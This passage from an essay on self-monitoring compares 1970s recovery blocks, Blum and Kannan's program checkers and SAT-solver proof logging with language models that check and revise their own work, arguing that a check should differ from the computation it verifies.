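In 1975 the British computer scientist Brian Randell described the recovery block, which is a way of organising a program so that it can survive its own bugs. The programmer writes several routines for the same job, preferably by different methods, and an acceptance test for the result. The program then works as follows:

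1. It saves its current state.
2. It runs the first routine and applies the acceptance test.
3. If the result passes, it carries on.
4. If the result fails, it restores the saved state and runs the next routine.
5. If every routine fails, it reports an error to the larger program that contains the block.

This is backtracking, except that the program goes back because a routine has done its job badly. We could repair the four-queens program this way. For each queen on a finished board, the acceptance test would add the row and column numbers and subtract one from the other. If two queens have the same sum or the same difference, they share a diagonal. On the board 1 2 3 4, every difference is zero, so the program would reject the board and start again with a second version of the attack test. On 2 4 1 3, no two queens have the same sum or the same difference, so the board would pass.

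An acceptance test can be too weak. If a test for a sorting routine checks only that the numbers are in order and have the right total, it will accept 2 and 3 in place of 1 and 4.

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced program checkers in 1989. A checker takes a program and its answer to a particular problem, and may ask the program further questions before deciding whether to trust it. One of their examples concerns a program that says whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points. Suppose it says that networks A and B are different. The checker secretly picks A or B, renames all its points at random, and asks the program whether the result is the same network as A. If A and B really are different, a correct program will answer yes whenever the checker picked A and no whenever it picked B. But if A and B are the same, the renamed network contains no clue about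 which one the checker picked, and the program's answer will fit the choice only half the time. The chance that a wrong answer survives $k$ rounds is at most

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

After 20 rounds, it's less than one in a million.

Modern conflict-driven solvers take a third approach. Anyone can check the values a solver finds to satisfy a formula, but a report that no such values exist gives them nothing to check, and a bug could easily produce a false one. Solvers can therefore write out a proof, essentially a list of the clauses they learned, and a separate, much simpler program confirms that each clause follows from the earlier ones. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used this method to settle a long-standing question about Pythagorean triples, with a proof of about 200 terabytes.

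### Engineered checks as self-monitoring

A solver that only writes out a proof doesn't monitor itself. The checking happens outside the solver, usually after it has stopped, and has no effect on its search.

The recovery block has a much better claim to self-monitoring. It tracks the quality of its own processing and uses that to decide what to do next, which is all the definition requires. Its acceptance test only examines a result, and would reject the same result from any other source. A sceptic could object to this, but it is equally true of a model that finds a wrong product by reading its own text. Anyone who counts the model's correction as self-monitoring should count the recovery block too.

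Blum and Kannan's checker goes further. When the program outputs that two networks are different, its answer contains no inconsistency for the checker to find, so the checker tests whether the program is reliable on this question. If we keep the same two networks but replace a good program with a bad one, the checker's verdict changes. A program with a built-in checker that withheld answers it had found untrustworthy would therefore pass the test in which the task stays fixed and the system's reliability varies. None of the experiments on language models shows as much.

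Detecting one's own mistakes does distinguish some revisions from an ordinary search program's backtracking, so the third premise is false of those revisions. But this only helps the case for reasoning models if older programs can't do the same, and some can. A defender of the argument could rewrite it with recovery blocks in place of search programs. The second premise would then be that detecting a fault in one's own work and recovering from it is not self-monitoring, which is much harder to believe than the original. It seems better to accept that some programs in the 1970s had a limited form of self-monitoring.

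A model could still do more than these programs. The recovery block checks only what its programmer decided to check, and it always runs the same routine first, however often that routine has failed. A programmer could easily add a count of failures, but would have to decide in advance what to count. A model that had miscalculated two products might check the third more carefully without checking its algebra any more than before. It might also make this kind of adjustment for mistakes that nobody had listed. It would also have to distinguish its own mistakes from errors in the question or in somebody else's data, as Collins and colleagues' chess program did in a small way.

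A model also needs a check that doesn't share the faults of the work it's checking. Randell wanted routines with different designs for this reason, and Blum and Kannan required the checker to do much less work than the program, so that it couldn't be a second copy with the same bug. A language model uses the same weights to calculate and to check. If it has learned that 4 × 228 is 902, it will probably approve 902 on rereading. It can avoid this error by checking in a different way, for example by dividing 902 by 4 and finding that the result isn't a whole number.
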